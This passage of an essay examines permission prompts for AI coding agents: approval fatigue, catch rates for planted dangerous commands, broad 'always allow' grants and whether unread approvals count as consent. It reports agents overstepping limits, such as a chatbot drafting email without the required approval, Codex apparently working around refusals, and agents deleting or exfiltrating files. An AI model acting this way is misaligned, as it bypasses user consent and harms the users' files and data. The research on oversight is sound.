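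This also explains part of the gap between plans and prompts. A plan is the natural place to object to the agent's approach, and a user who rejects one may only want changes to it. Once the user approves a plan, most of the commands that follow just carry it out. The 39% figure shows that users read some of what Claude Code puts in front of them, but not that they would have refused more commands if they had read those too.

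In studies of code review, too, it is hard to tell whether reviewers have become habituated or the agents' work has improved. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) from AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, while approvals of pull requests written by people fell over roughly the same months. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on the agents' code, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign of habituation. But better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments, and they acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved.

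### One dangerous command per session

The simplest way to measure a catch rate is to plant requests that researchers know are harmful. Anthropic did this in a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of auto mode's automated reviewer on the same commands.

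The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the reviewer blocked 937 (89%). The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused six that the reviewer allowed.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, chance adds an uncertainty of only about two percentage points either way to the 13.6%.

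Testers refused six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, so combining the two would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. This suggests that a person this inattentive adds little as a second check. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, so the ones it missed were probably harder for people to recognize too.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but the decline accounts for only a small part of the dangerous commands that testers missed. If they had refused 17% throughout, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143, and 874 would still have got through.

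Most testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts. They may have brought the habit of approving from their ordinary work, as the experiments on notifications and warnings would predict. They may also have been unsure what to refuse. The students in the three-week Android experiment did far better at first, but the researchers had told them exactly what to reject.

### How much weight the result can bear

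The experiment's biggest weakness is that the testers had nothing of their own to protect. A tester might have knowingly approved a command that would destroy files because they belonged to a test environment, and that approval would count as a miss. The laboratory setting raised click-through rates in older browser studies in much the same way. This effect doesn't apply to the automated reviewer, so the comparison favours it.

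Developers working on their own projects may well catch more than 13.6%, because the testers had nothing at stake. The lack of stakes probably matters more than the two advantages the testers should have had. People tend to be more careful when they know someone is evaluating them, and a clearly dangerous command is easier to spot than much of the overreach in real sessions.

The figures for long sessions are weaker evidence than the overall result. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall in refusals from 17% to 5% compares different people. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have had different tasks or been more inclined to click quickly. If the refusal rate was never above 17%, there were also at most about 300 of these testers, because a larger group would have pulled the average below 13.6%. A 5% refusal rate among them would be at most about 15 refusals.

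A catch rate is also hard to interpret without a rate of false refusals, because a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic doesn't report false refusals for this experiment. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that the reviewer blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls by its employees but missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. Those cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so some users do catch overreach in their own work.

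In that earlier post, Anthropic called auto mode arguably a regression for users who approve every action carefully, and "not a drop-in replacement" for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. In the August post, Anthropic compares auto mode with the average user clicking through prompts, a much lower standard, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

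Anthropic also looked at real work, where users had something to lose. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026 and had a model grade how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, so people who did riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurred in all sessions of each kind. Broad standing grants such as `python *` stay in force only in Manual mode, so a harmful action in that mode may never have produced a prompt. Some of the difference may therefore come from old grants rather than careless approval of prompts.

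Finally, Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on the announcement, software developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wants more independent confirmation, mainly of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

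### Catch rates in other studies

No outside team appears to have repeated Anthropic's experiment. In the closest study, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 unpaid volunteers judged 12 requests each. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv". The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, but the agent built the file from raw invoice data.

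The researchers divided the volunteers among four versions of the prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

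With the short description, the volunteers caught 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. They probably missed many of the others because the prompt didn't contain the information they needed, rather than through carelessness. Adding that information accounts for most of the improvement. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but with only 20 people per version, the adjusted difference from the log could be from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more.

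The better prompts also took longer to read. At 33 seconds each, the developer's sixty prompts would have taken her 33 minutes.

People also caught more in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. But harmful or unwanted requests were much more common in both studies, making up half the requests in one and seven of the 18 actions in the other, while Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a whole session. Someone who finds a problem in every second prompt has good reason to keep reading. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the main risk when violations are rare.

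So 45% and 59.6% are probably too high for everyday use, and 13.6% may be too low. The most important figure is how often developers catch a rare harmful request on their own projects, which none of these studies measured.

That figure would be hard to pin down because people disagree about which requests are harmful. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged the risk of 125 agent actions and reached only moderate agreement, with a score of 0.52 where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Anthropic largely avoided this problem by using clearly dangerous commands, so its catch rate covers few borderline cases like the one with the old branches.

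### What developers say they do

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Some look only at particular details, such as the file name (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). One interviewee who reads and approves requests by hand called it "exhausting". Another said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

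Most respondents said they pay more attention when the risk is higher. About 77% look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. Some are more careful at work than on personal projects. They relax when the agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do, and when they have seen many similar requests. A third said they had become less careful over time.

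In the survey, 61.7% also said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never let it run commands with full administrator rights. These are stated intentions, and people can act on them only if they recognize such requests.

Respondents reported less careful review when Wu and colleagues asked about seven specific types of action. Of these respondents, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other secrets to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

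Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how much they hear about incidents and how many prompts they click through. The survey can't show what causes the association. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of code changes, were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other types of action without close review.

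### Self-reported care and measured catch rates

These accounts are hard to reconcile with the experiment. If 47.7% of Anthropic's testers had read the dangerous command carefully and refused it, there would have been about 500 refusals instead of 143. The comparison is rough because the two groups differ and the testers had less to lose. Still, the gap is wide, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that more people have become careless than the third who admitted it.

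People may honestly misreport how much they read because they don't realize how little it is. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 12 people, found that users can describe paying less attention but may not recognize it while it is happening. Confidence is also a poor guide to what people notice. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 303 people, 75.3% felt confident that they could perceive AI risks, but only 8.6% noticed when an attacker had turned their agent against them.

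### Why repeated approval is not the same as preference

People can't reliably report their own attention, and Salerno and colleagues reject the inference that repeatedly approving the same kind of command makes a user's wishes clear. Their interviewees described approving requests because the prompts had become familiar, because there were too many to read, or because they were rushing to finish something. One said of repeated, similar requests that after a while "I stopped caring", so a record of that person's approvals would show steady agreement even after they had stopped deciding.

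Some repeated approvals do express a preference. In the survey, 57% said they were more likely to grant permission when they trusted the tool or its maker, whether from experience or reputation, and an agent that has worked well for months may have earned that trust. But a record of approvals doesn't show whether the user considered each request or approved it out of fatigue. Salerno and colleagues therefore argue that software should not take repeated approval alone as evidence that the user wants it to make the same decision for her in future.

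A refusal can be just as hard to interpret. One interviewee used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, and refused several requests. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee felt it had found a way around the refusals. It may have found an acceptable alternative, but the interviewee couldn't tell. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. For example, someone who refuses to let an agent open a password file may also mean that it shouldn't get the password any other way.

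The program's record of the developer's afternoon would show sixty approvals and no refusals. She read about a dozen of those requests with some care, but the record would not show which ones.

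## What an "always allow" grant covers and how long it lasts

The developer's sixtieth answer had a longer effect than the other fifty-nine because it stored the rule `python *`. That answer determined which tool the agent may use, with what arguments, where and for how long.

| | What she probably wanted | What the rule permits |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Tool | The short Python commands she had been approving | The shell tool, for any command that starts with `python` |
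| Arguments | Counting, searching and renaming files | Any text after `python`, including a whole program |
| Reach | The project's own files | Every file that her user account can open |
| Duration | This clean-up | Every session in this repository until she removes the rule |

The rule allows so much because the agent's shell commands run with the user's own privileges. A sandbox would limit what those commands can access, but the user would have to turn it on.

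A user's "always allow" rule is normally saved in a file that stays on her own machine. Rules in a project's shared settings also reach her colleagues, but Anthropic says that Claude Code first lists them in a dialog where each colleague chooses whether to trust the folder. Colleagues can therefore read the rules first, but the dialog is one more prompt to answer.

To withdraw a rule, the developer types `/permissions`, which lists all her rules and the file each one comes from. If she deletes a rule, the change takes effect at the agent's next tool call, even in the middle of a task. But she has to remember that the rule exists, because it has no expiry date, unlike the permissions that recent versions of Android withdraw from unused apps.

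### How a narrow answer becomes a broad rule

According to Anthropic, Claude Code offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything the approval would allow. The developer's prompt met this standard by showing her `python *`, but to understand it she had to know that the asterisk stands for any text and that Python will run a program typed directly after its name.

In *Claude Code (Part 4)*, the blogger haddley describes choosing "don't ask again" the first time the agent ran a command in PowerShell, Microsoft's command language. Claude Code then saved a rule covering every command that begins with `pwsh`, the program that runs PowerShell scripts.

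Small differences in wording can greatly change what a rule allows. The rule `git log *` lets the agent look through a repository's history, while `git *` allows every command in Git, the program that tracks changes to the code. The rule `git * main` allows more than its last word suggests, because the asterisk also covers an option that makes Git start another program. Claude Code warns about rules of this last kind when it starts.

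It also makes exceptions. A rule for `find *`, which searches for files, doesn't cover `find` commands that delete the files they find. Such exceptions protect only against dangers that Anthropic's engineers thought of.

A grant can also be too broad because it is tied to the agent's working folder, and the tool may search a different one. Li and colleagues give a hypothetical example. A user asks an agent to answer a customer's question about a product. The agent tries to email a brochure and search for pricing data, and the user, tired of prompts, chooses "always allow" for file search. Later the agent runs the same search tool on `/home/`, which holds users' personal files. It compresses a sensitive file it finds there and emails it to someone outside the company, using an email tool that the user has also allowed.

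Limiting the search grant to the sales folder would not have helped. In hosts that offer such a limit, the agent can search without a prompt only while it works in that folder, but the search itself can still go anywhere. Li and colleagues built a program called ConLeash to offer users narrower choices.

Claude Code's rules for MCP tools have the same weakness. A rule can allow one tool from a server or all of them, but Anthropic says the program skips any MCP rule in a settings file that specifies arguments. An "always allow" rule for an email tool therefore covers every recipient and every attachment. Access to accounts can be similarly broad. Li and colleagues warn that a user who lets an agent review one public issue on GitHub, a site where developers store code, may also give it access to every repository the tool can reach.

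### How many people have broad grants

Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created an allow rule for shell commands. It says 5% allowed any shell command and "another 43%" had rules for interpreters, programs such as Python that run whatever code they receive. Anthropic considers these rules essentially the same as allowing everything.

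The wording leaves unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. If they are shares of all active users, about 97% of the people who had written a rule had a very broad one. If they are shares of only those with rules, the figure is 48%, or about 24% of all active users. Even the lower figure is high for a permission that allows nearly anything. The share of users with allow rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

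Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command or used bypassPermissions, the mode that skips nearly all checks. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines people who once stored a rule for `npm test` with people who turned off nearly every prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode, which is the clearest sign of how often people work without checks. Some of those sessions may have been reasonably safe, since Anthropic advises people to use the mode only in isolated environments, but the figure doesn't separate isolated sessions from those on a developer's ordinary machine.

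These numbers date from before auto mode became the default, so they show what people did while Claude Code still asked by default.

### Do experienced users switch from approving to monitoring?

The June figures don't show why people grant so much. They may be tired of prompts, or experienced users may have learned what the agent does well and prefer to watch it work, stepping in when something goes wrong.

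Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) supports this second explanation. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had risen above 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

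Anthropic concludes that experienced users aren't necessarily giving up oversight, because they seem to monitor agents actively instead of approving each action. Inattention alone would not easily explain why these users interrupt more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses instead that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but rose by only four percentage points.

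The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of monitoring than it looks. A user who reviews every action can object by denying permission at the prompt, and Anthropic notes that such users rarely need to interrupt. Once she turns the prompts off, she has to interrupt to object. Interruptions could therefore rise even if she watched the agent less closely.

Anthropic mentions two other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input. The product's defaults may also account for some of the shift towards automatic approval, because every new user at that time started with prompts and had to change the settings to avoid them.

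The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The data on experience covered only people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the beginning.

Anthropic's model sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other common cases, the user had enough help already, wanted to take the next step herself or had changed the requirements. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but most of the interruptions seem to have been meant to get the work done.

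Monitoring works better for that purpose than for preventing sudden damage. A user who sees the agent taking the wrong approach can stop it after a minute and lose little, but the script that deleted the developer's recordings could have finished before she read its first line.

The study measured sessions with no manual approval, so it doesn't directly test single stored rules. The developer with the `python *` rule still got prompts for other commands, which could easily have made her think she was reviewing everything that mattered, whereas someone who turns off every prompt knows she has done so.

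### Grants that users could not withdraw

In a 2026 walkthrough of five commercial agents, Michael and Roesner tested whether users could take permissions back. They used a new account in a clean environment for each agent. Where the agent allowed it, they granted access to a Gmail account or a folder and tried tasks under each available setting. They then revoked the permission and repeated the tasks to see whether the agent could still do them.

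Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw folder access within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, once a user had allowed it to read or delete files there. A new session started without the permission, but the old session stayed in the app's history and still had the permission when they reopened it, even though a warning in the prompt had suggested otherwise. As far as they could tell, a user who wanted to end the access for good had to use operating system features or uninstall the app.

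In Cowork, a grant "for this session" could last as long as the conversation stayed in the history. If the user returned to that conversation months later for an unrelated reason, the agent would again be able to delete files in the folder.

The walkthrough also found the opposite problem, an approval that the user had never given. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking for permission, even though the tool was set to "Needs approval". When the researchers asked why, it claimed to have inferred permission from their request. Michael and Roesner concluded that a language model sometimes reviews such calls in place of the user, without telling her. She could turn this off only by removing the agent's access to the tool.

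They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. Their explanation is an inference, because they could not inspect the product's internal workings and a chatbot's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence. The browser's log is stronger evidence that the prompt was missing. Codex was more open about automated review, with a visible setting that was off by default, but users could only turn it on for all tools in a session.

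Many of the permission systems that researchers have proposed for agents also don't clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 such systems and found only six that did, two of which allowed changes only between sessions.

In an update dated October 22, 2026, Anthropic has since announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, an automated check openly reviews actions, so when no prompt appears, the reviewer is not necessarily hidden. The announcement doesn't mention the email draft or the folder permissions in Cowork.

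The change also means that someone who earlier chose "always allow" to avoid interruptions may have exempted the tool from automated checks as well. Anthropic's *Use Cowork safely* explains that in the mode that approves actions automatically, Claude screens each action before it runs, except those of connector tools the user has set to "Always allow". Claude still screens these tools' actions if the connector marks the tool as destructive. In Claude Code, too, allow rules apply before the automated check, except for very broad rules, which auto mode suspends.

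Cowork separately requires the user's explicit permission for permanent deletion. The exemption matters more for an email tool, because nobody can take back a sent message.

### Lost and damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest collection of cases in which agents damaged or leaked files. "YOLO mode" is a popular name for settings that approve everything. The collection covers 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub's issue pages, where users report software faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

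Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing any effect.

Zhong and colleagues found that the way users review actions contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the agent was running with automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. These counts overlap.

One of the uninformative prompts asked for permission to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. In another example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file outside the project folder. The prompt showed a dense one-line script and offered "don't ask again" for `sed -i`, a command that edits files directly. Someone who couldn't follow the script could still have granted lasting permission to change files.

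The reports can't show how risky automatic approval is. People are more likely to post about a lost drive than about a session where nothing went wrong, and those who write on GitHub are mostly technical. The researchers also didn't know how many sessions ran without trouble. Automatic approval appears in 28% of the reports, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that began in bypassPermissions mode in June 2026. The two figures cover different products and periods, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but it shows why a count of reports alone can't establish that automatic approval makes harm more likely.

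The researchers' account of the causes also depends on judgment. They labelled 100 reports by hand, used an agent to label the full set, then reviewed its work and refined their definitions. They conclude that excessive and uninformative prompts drive users to choose "always allow". That is plausible and agrees with what developers say in interviews, but a report of a lost file often won't include the reason the user had turned the prompts off.

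The collection is better evidence of how far damage can spread and whether people can repair it. Of the confirmed incidents and demonstrated attacks, 42% affected something outside the project, such as personal files, system files or passwords. Where the reports made clear whether the user could recover, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent.

In a case that closely resembles the developer's, a Cursor user turned off the editor's deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. This also exposed the other files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The account comes from the user's own public report, which Zhong and colleagues summarize only briefly.

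## Whether approving an unread prompt is consent

The developer's sixtieth answer let one Python command run immediately and stored a rule for later ones. The command that ran immediately is the simpler test of consent, because the prompt showed it in full and she could have refused it with one keystroke. Suppose it renamed 200 recordings whose old file names were the only record of when she made them. She would have refused if she had read the prompt.

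The moral question is whether the people who build and run the agent had the developer's permission to change her files in this way, since a program can't wrong anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the usual conditions for consent in medicine: the person must be capable of deciding, know enough about what she is agreeing to, and agree voluntarily. The developer was capable of deciding and nobody forced her to agree, but she may not have known enough, and she may not have decided anything at all.

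### Authorizing an act and satisfying the rules

A patient can sign a hospital consent form without understanding any of it. *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's 1986 book on informed consent, addresses such cases by distinguishing two meanings of the term. The first is autonomous authorization, in which a person intentionally authorizes an act with substantial understanding and without being substantially controlled by others. The second is effective consent, which is whatever satisfies an institution's rules.

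Authorization and effective consent can exist without each other. In one example, a well-informed 19-year-old agrees to give a kidney to her twin sister in a state where the age of consent to surgery is 21. She has authorized the operation, but her consent isn't effective. Conversely, a North Carolina statute treated a signed consent form as valid if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient had not.

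The user's sixtieth approval was effective consent, because the program's rules required only a keystroke, but it wasn't authorization, because she didn't know what the command did. She may also have failed to authorize anything in a more basic sense, since pressing a key to get rid of a prompt is closer to submitting than to authorizing. For Faden and Beauchamp, a patient who merely submits to a doctor's orders hasn't authorized the treatment. To authorize it, the patient must understand that she is taking on some responsibility and giving someone else the authority to act.

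Approving an unread prompt can still be consent if the person already knows what they are approving. A physician who needs an operation can give informed consent without anyone explaining the procedure to her. Similarly, a developer who had just told the agent exactly how to rename her files could consent to the command without reading the prompt.

A drawback of this account is its high standard, which was designed for surgery and medical research. Faden and Beauchamp accept that the idea could extend to appliance repairs, for example, but they keep the term "informed consent" for medicine and research. If every tool call needed autonomous authorization, much of an agent's ordinary work would lack it. Faden and Beauchamp address this problem in medicine by leaving many routine, low-risk decisions to the doctor. Likewise, an agent could list a folder without anyone's consent but would need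 consent to rename the recordings.

They also offer a way to compare sets of consent rules. Other things being equal, the better set produces more real authorizations, accepts fewer empty ones and rejects fewer real ones. By that test, a product that prompts its user sixty times in an afternoon could do worse than one that prompts her five times.

*Why effective consent presupposes autonomous authorisation* challenges the separation of legally valid consent from autonomous authorisation. Calling consent legally valid implies that the person made a real decision, even when they didn't, which is why some critics call it a legal fiction. A log entry that reads "approved by user" similarly implies that the developer made a real decision.

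*The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) offers a rival account that puts less weight on understanding. It rejects autonomous authorization as the test of valid consent in clinical research, and holds that a researcher who has explained a study properly may rely on a volunteer's agreement even if the volunteer misunderstood. Whether her sixtieth click was valid consent would then depend on how the product obtained it. The product showed her the command and made refusal easy, but it put the renaming in the same box as dozens of trivial requests. The drawback of this approach is that a scrupulously fair prompt could make the renaming permissible even though she had no idea it was happening.

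### A state of mind or a message

Philosophers also disagree about whether consent is a state of mind or something communicated between people. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, argue that it is just an attitude. On this view, consent can exist unspoken, unlike a promise, which must be communicated to exist. The click is then only evidence of what the developer was thinking.

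Some versions of the view require her to have intended the renaming, while others require only that she decided she had no complaint about it. If she was thinking about dinner, she did neither and didn't consent. But if she had decided earlier that the agent could rename anything, she had consented before the prompt appeared.

If consent is a private attitude, nobody else can tell whether a user who approved a prompt consented, because the log looks the same either way. Consent is supposed to let other people know what they may do, and a private attitude can't do that on its own.

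Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, holds that consent always requires public behaviour, and that when the stakes are high this behaviour must communicate the consent. Clicking "approve" is public behaviour, but as Alexander and colleagues describe his position, the communication must express an appropriate attitude and can't replace it. A click with no decision behind it is therefore not consent on his account or theirs.

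The two accounts differ on whether a user who wants something but hasn't said so has consented to it. When the Claude chatbot created an email draft without the prompt its settings called for, the user may have been happy to have the draft. For Alexander and colleagues, the right attitude would have been enough for consent. Dougherty would also require behaviour that expressed it. A drawback of his account is that it condemns some acts that the person affected fully wanted.

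The developer's sixtieth click, on a prompt she hasn't read, is clearly consent only if expressing agreement is enough by itself. This view is appealing because people who rely on a "yes" can't know what the person giving it was thinking. But suppose a prompt appears while she is typing, and she presses Enter for her editor but selects "Yes" on the prompt instead. Few people would call that consent. A defender of the view could require that she meant to answer the prompt, but then consent would depend partly on her state of mind.

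Software makers can decide whether to ask for consent without settling this dispute. Dougherty's *Affirmative Consent and Due Diligence* defends policies that require explicit consent to sex on the grounds that people need good evidence of consent before they act, whatever consent is. *Why Communication Is Needed for Consent* (2016), a summary of his earlier work, points out that if consent is only an attitude, such policies demand more than morality does, in order to reduce risk.

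Late in a session, Anthropic's testers approved about 95% of dangerous commands. Even if a user who approved dangerous commands at that rate also approved every command she wanted, she would be only about 1.05 times as likely to approve a wanted command as a dangerous one (1 ÷ 0.95), so her click would be almost no evidence of what she wanted.

A better prompt can make a user's approval more informative. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people shown the clearest prompt were about 3.5 times as likely to approve a harmless request as an unsafe one. However, the two experiments differ too much for a close comparison.

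### When agreeing becomes routine

Ploug and Holm brought this problem into medical ethics in *Informed consent and routinisation* (2013). Consent becomes routinised when people give it out of habit, without reflecting on what they are allowing. Ploug and Holm argue that this threatens a patient's autonomy, which informed consent is meant to protect. A doctor can follow the consent procedure correctly and still get agreement that the patient would have given to almost any request.

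Their evidence came from a large survey about the internet, which found routinised consent in several kinds of online interaction, including some where people shared health information. The extent varied with the kind of information. People are bad at noticing their own habits, so a survey may understate the problem. It also can't show how the same people behave when a surgeon hands them a consent form.

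Routinised consent is a different failure from misunderstanding. The developer knows what a renaming command does and would have understood this one if she had read it, so more information would not have helped.

A person can act from habit and still be making a choice. A vegetarian who turns down meat without thinking is acting on her own decision, and her habit responds to what she is offered, since she would accept beans. A developer's habit of approving prompts would count for more as consent if an unusual command made her stop. Experiments on repeated warnings suggest that such habits often fail this test, because people come to overlook the differences that should make them stop.

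### The case from contract law

Contract law is much stricter about not reading. Its "duty to read" doctrine binds people to terms they had the opportunity to read before signing. The US Supreme Court held in 1875 that a man who won't read what he signs "alone is responsible for his omission". *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* (Ayres and Schwartz, 2014) cites this case along with others in which courts applied the duty even to illiterate people.

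Holding customers to contracts they haven't read makes sense because a business can't see whether they have read them. If unread terms didn't bind a customer, she could keep the deals that turned out well and escape the others. Similarly, if not reading a prompt were an excuse, a developer could approve 60 commands, keep the results of 59 and disown the one that went wrong.

Almost nobody reads these terms, but courts usually enforce them anyway. Ayres and Schwartz cite a study of 45,091 households in which only one or two of every thousand people shopping for software opened the licence agreement. One company put an offer of money in its licence, and four months passed before anyone claimed the $1,000. *Boilerplate's False Dichotomy* (2018) says courts usually enforce unread terms if the consumer had, at least in theory, notice of them and a chance to read them. *The Duty to Read the Unreadable*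 (2019) confirms that courts routinely enforce unread online agreements too.

By that standard, the developer has a weak case. She had one command to read, on the same screen as the buttons, and she could have refused it and kept using the agent.

The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn offered a subtler justification, which *Standard-Form Contracting in the Electronic Age* (Hillman and Rachlinski, 2002) defends for internet contracts. Llewellyn conceded that customers give "no assent at all" to the specific clauses of a standard form. In his view, they agree to the few terms they negotiated and to the general type of deal. They also give blanket assent to the form's other terms, as long as those terms aren't "unreasonable or indecent" and don't undercut what they negotiated.

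The developer had asked the agent to tidy her project. On Llewellyn's approach, she gave blanket assent to the ordinary steps of a clean-up, probably including some renaming. It is harder to say she assented to destroying the only record of 200 dates, since someone who asks for a tidy project doesn't expect to lose information. Her unread approvals would count as consent to most of the afternoon's commands, but arguably not to the one that destroyed the dates.

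The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, sets a similar limit in section 211(3). A term isn't part of the agreement if the business has reason to believe that the customer wouldn't have agreed had she known about it. Examples include "bizarre or oppressive" terms and terms that defeat the purpose of the deal.

Courts have used section 211(3) mostly in insurance cases, where a related doctrine protects the customer's reasonable expectations. Hillman and Rachlinski describe a burglary policy that required visible marks of forced entry. Under the doctrine, the insurer has to pay even if the burglar left no marks. But these limits may protect fewer people than they seem to. *The Restatement (Second) of Contracts § 211* (Zacks, 2016) calls the section a disappointment and says that it rarely comes up in disputes over standard contracts.

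Blanket assent also depends on features of standard forms that permission prompts lack. A business uses the same form for thousands of customers, so those who never read it can benefit when someone else does. Apple, for example, changed a clause in the licence for its book-making software after a public controversy. An agent writes each command for one user on one occasion, so if she doesn't read it, probably nobody else will. A court can also refuse to enforce an unfair term before the customer loses anything by it, whereas the dates are already gone by the time anyone judges the renaming unreasonable.

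Ayres and Schwartz would not require people to read terms in order to consent to them. Consumers also learn about terms from experience and from friends, and can consent to what they correctly expect. Under their proposal, courts would enforce even a buried term if it was at least as good as the typical consumer expected. They would enforce a worse term only if the seller had put it in a standard warning box reserved for terms consumers didn't expect. In a survey of 242 Facebook users, Ayres and Schwartz found that many of the site's terms met or exceeded expectations, while a few, including those on the privacy of "public" posts, were worse than most users thought.

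This proposal fits the developer's case well. She had learned from the first dozen prompts what the agent's short commands did, so her unread approvals of similar ones could count as consent. Her approval of the renaming might not, because it was worse than she expected and nothing in the prompt set it apart. The proposal is difficult to apply because someone has to find out what users expect. Researchers can survey people about a licence that stays the same for months, but an agent's command may exist for only a few seconds before the user answers.

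### Did she waive the information?

Another argument for treating an unread approval as consent is that a busy person can choose to do without information. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient can autonomously authorize her doctor to make every decision about her treatment, and they count this as informed consent even though she won't hear the details.

A waiver is a decision, and the law sometimes requires proof that someone made it. In North Dakota, people who mortgage their homes can waive a legal protection called the homestead exemption only through a conspicuous statement in the mortgage. They must sign and date the statement to show that they are "specifically and knowingly" giving up the protection.

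Suppose a colleague of the developer gets the same sixty prompts. At the tenth, he checks his backup, decides that nothing the agent does that day could set him back more than an hour, and approves the other fifty without looking, so he has waived the information in them. The developer gradually stopped reading without ever choosing to, but her log would look the same as his.

A user who approves sixty prompts without reading them has not necessarily decided not to read them, even if that decision would be sensible because reading them may take more effort than it saves.

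A harder objection is that by the fiftieth prompt, a user must know that she isn't reading them. Some users do know, and for them continuing to approve prompts starts to look like a choice, but others don't notice their attention fading.

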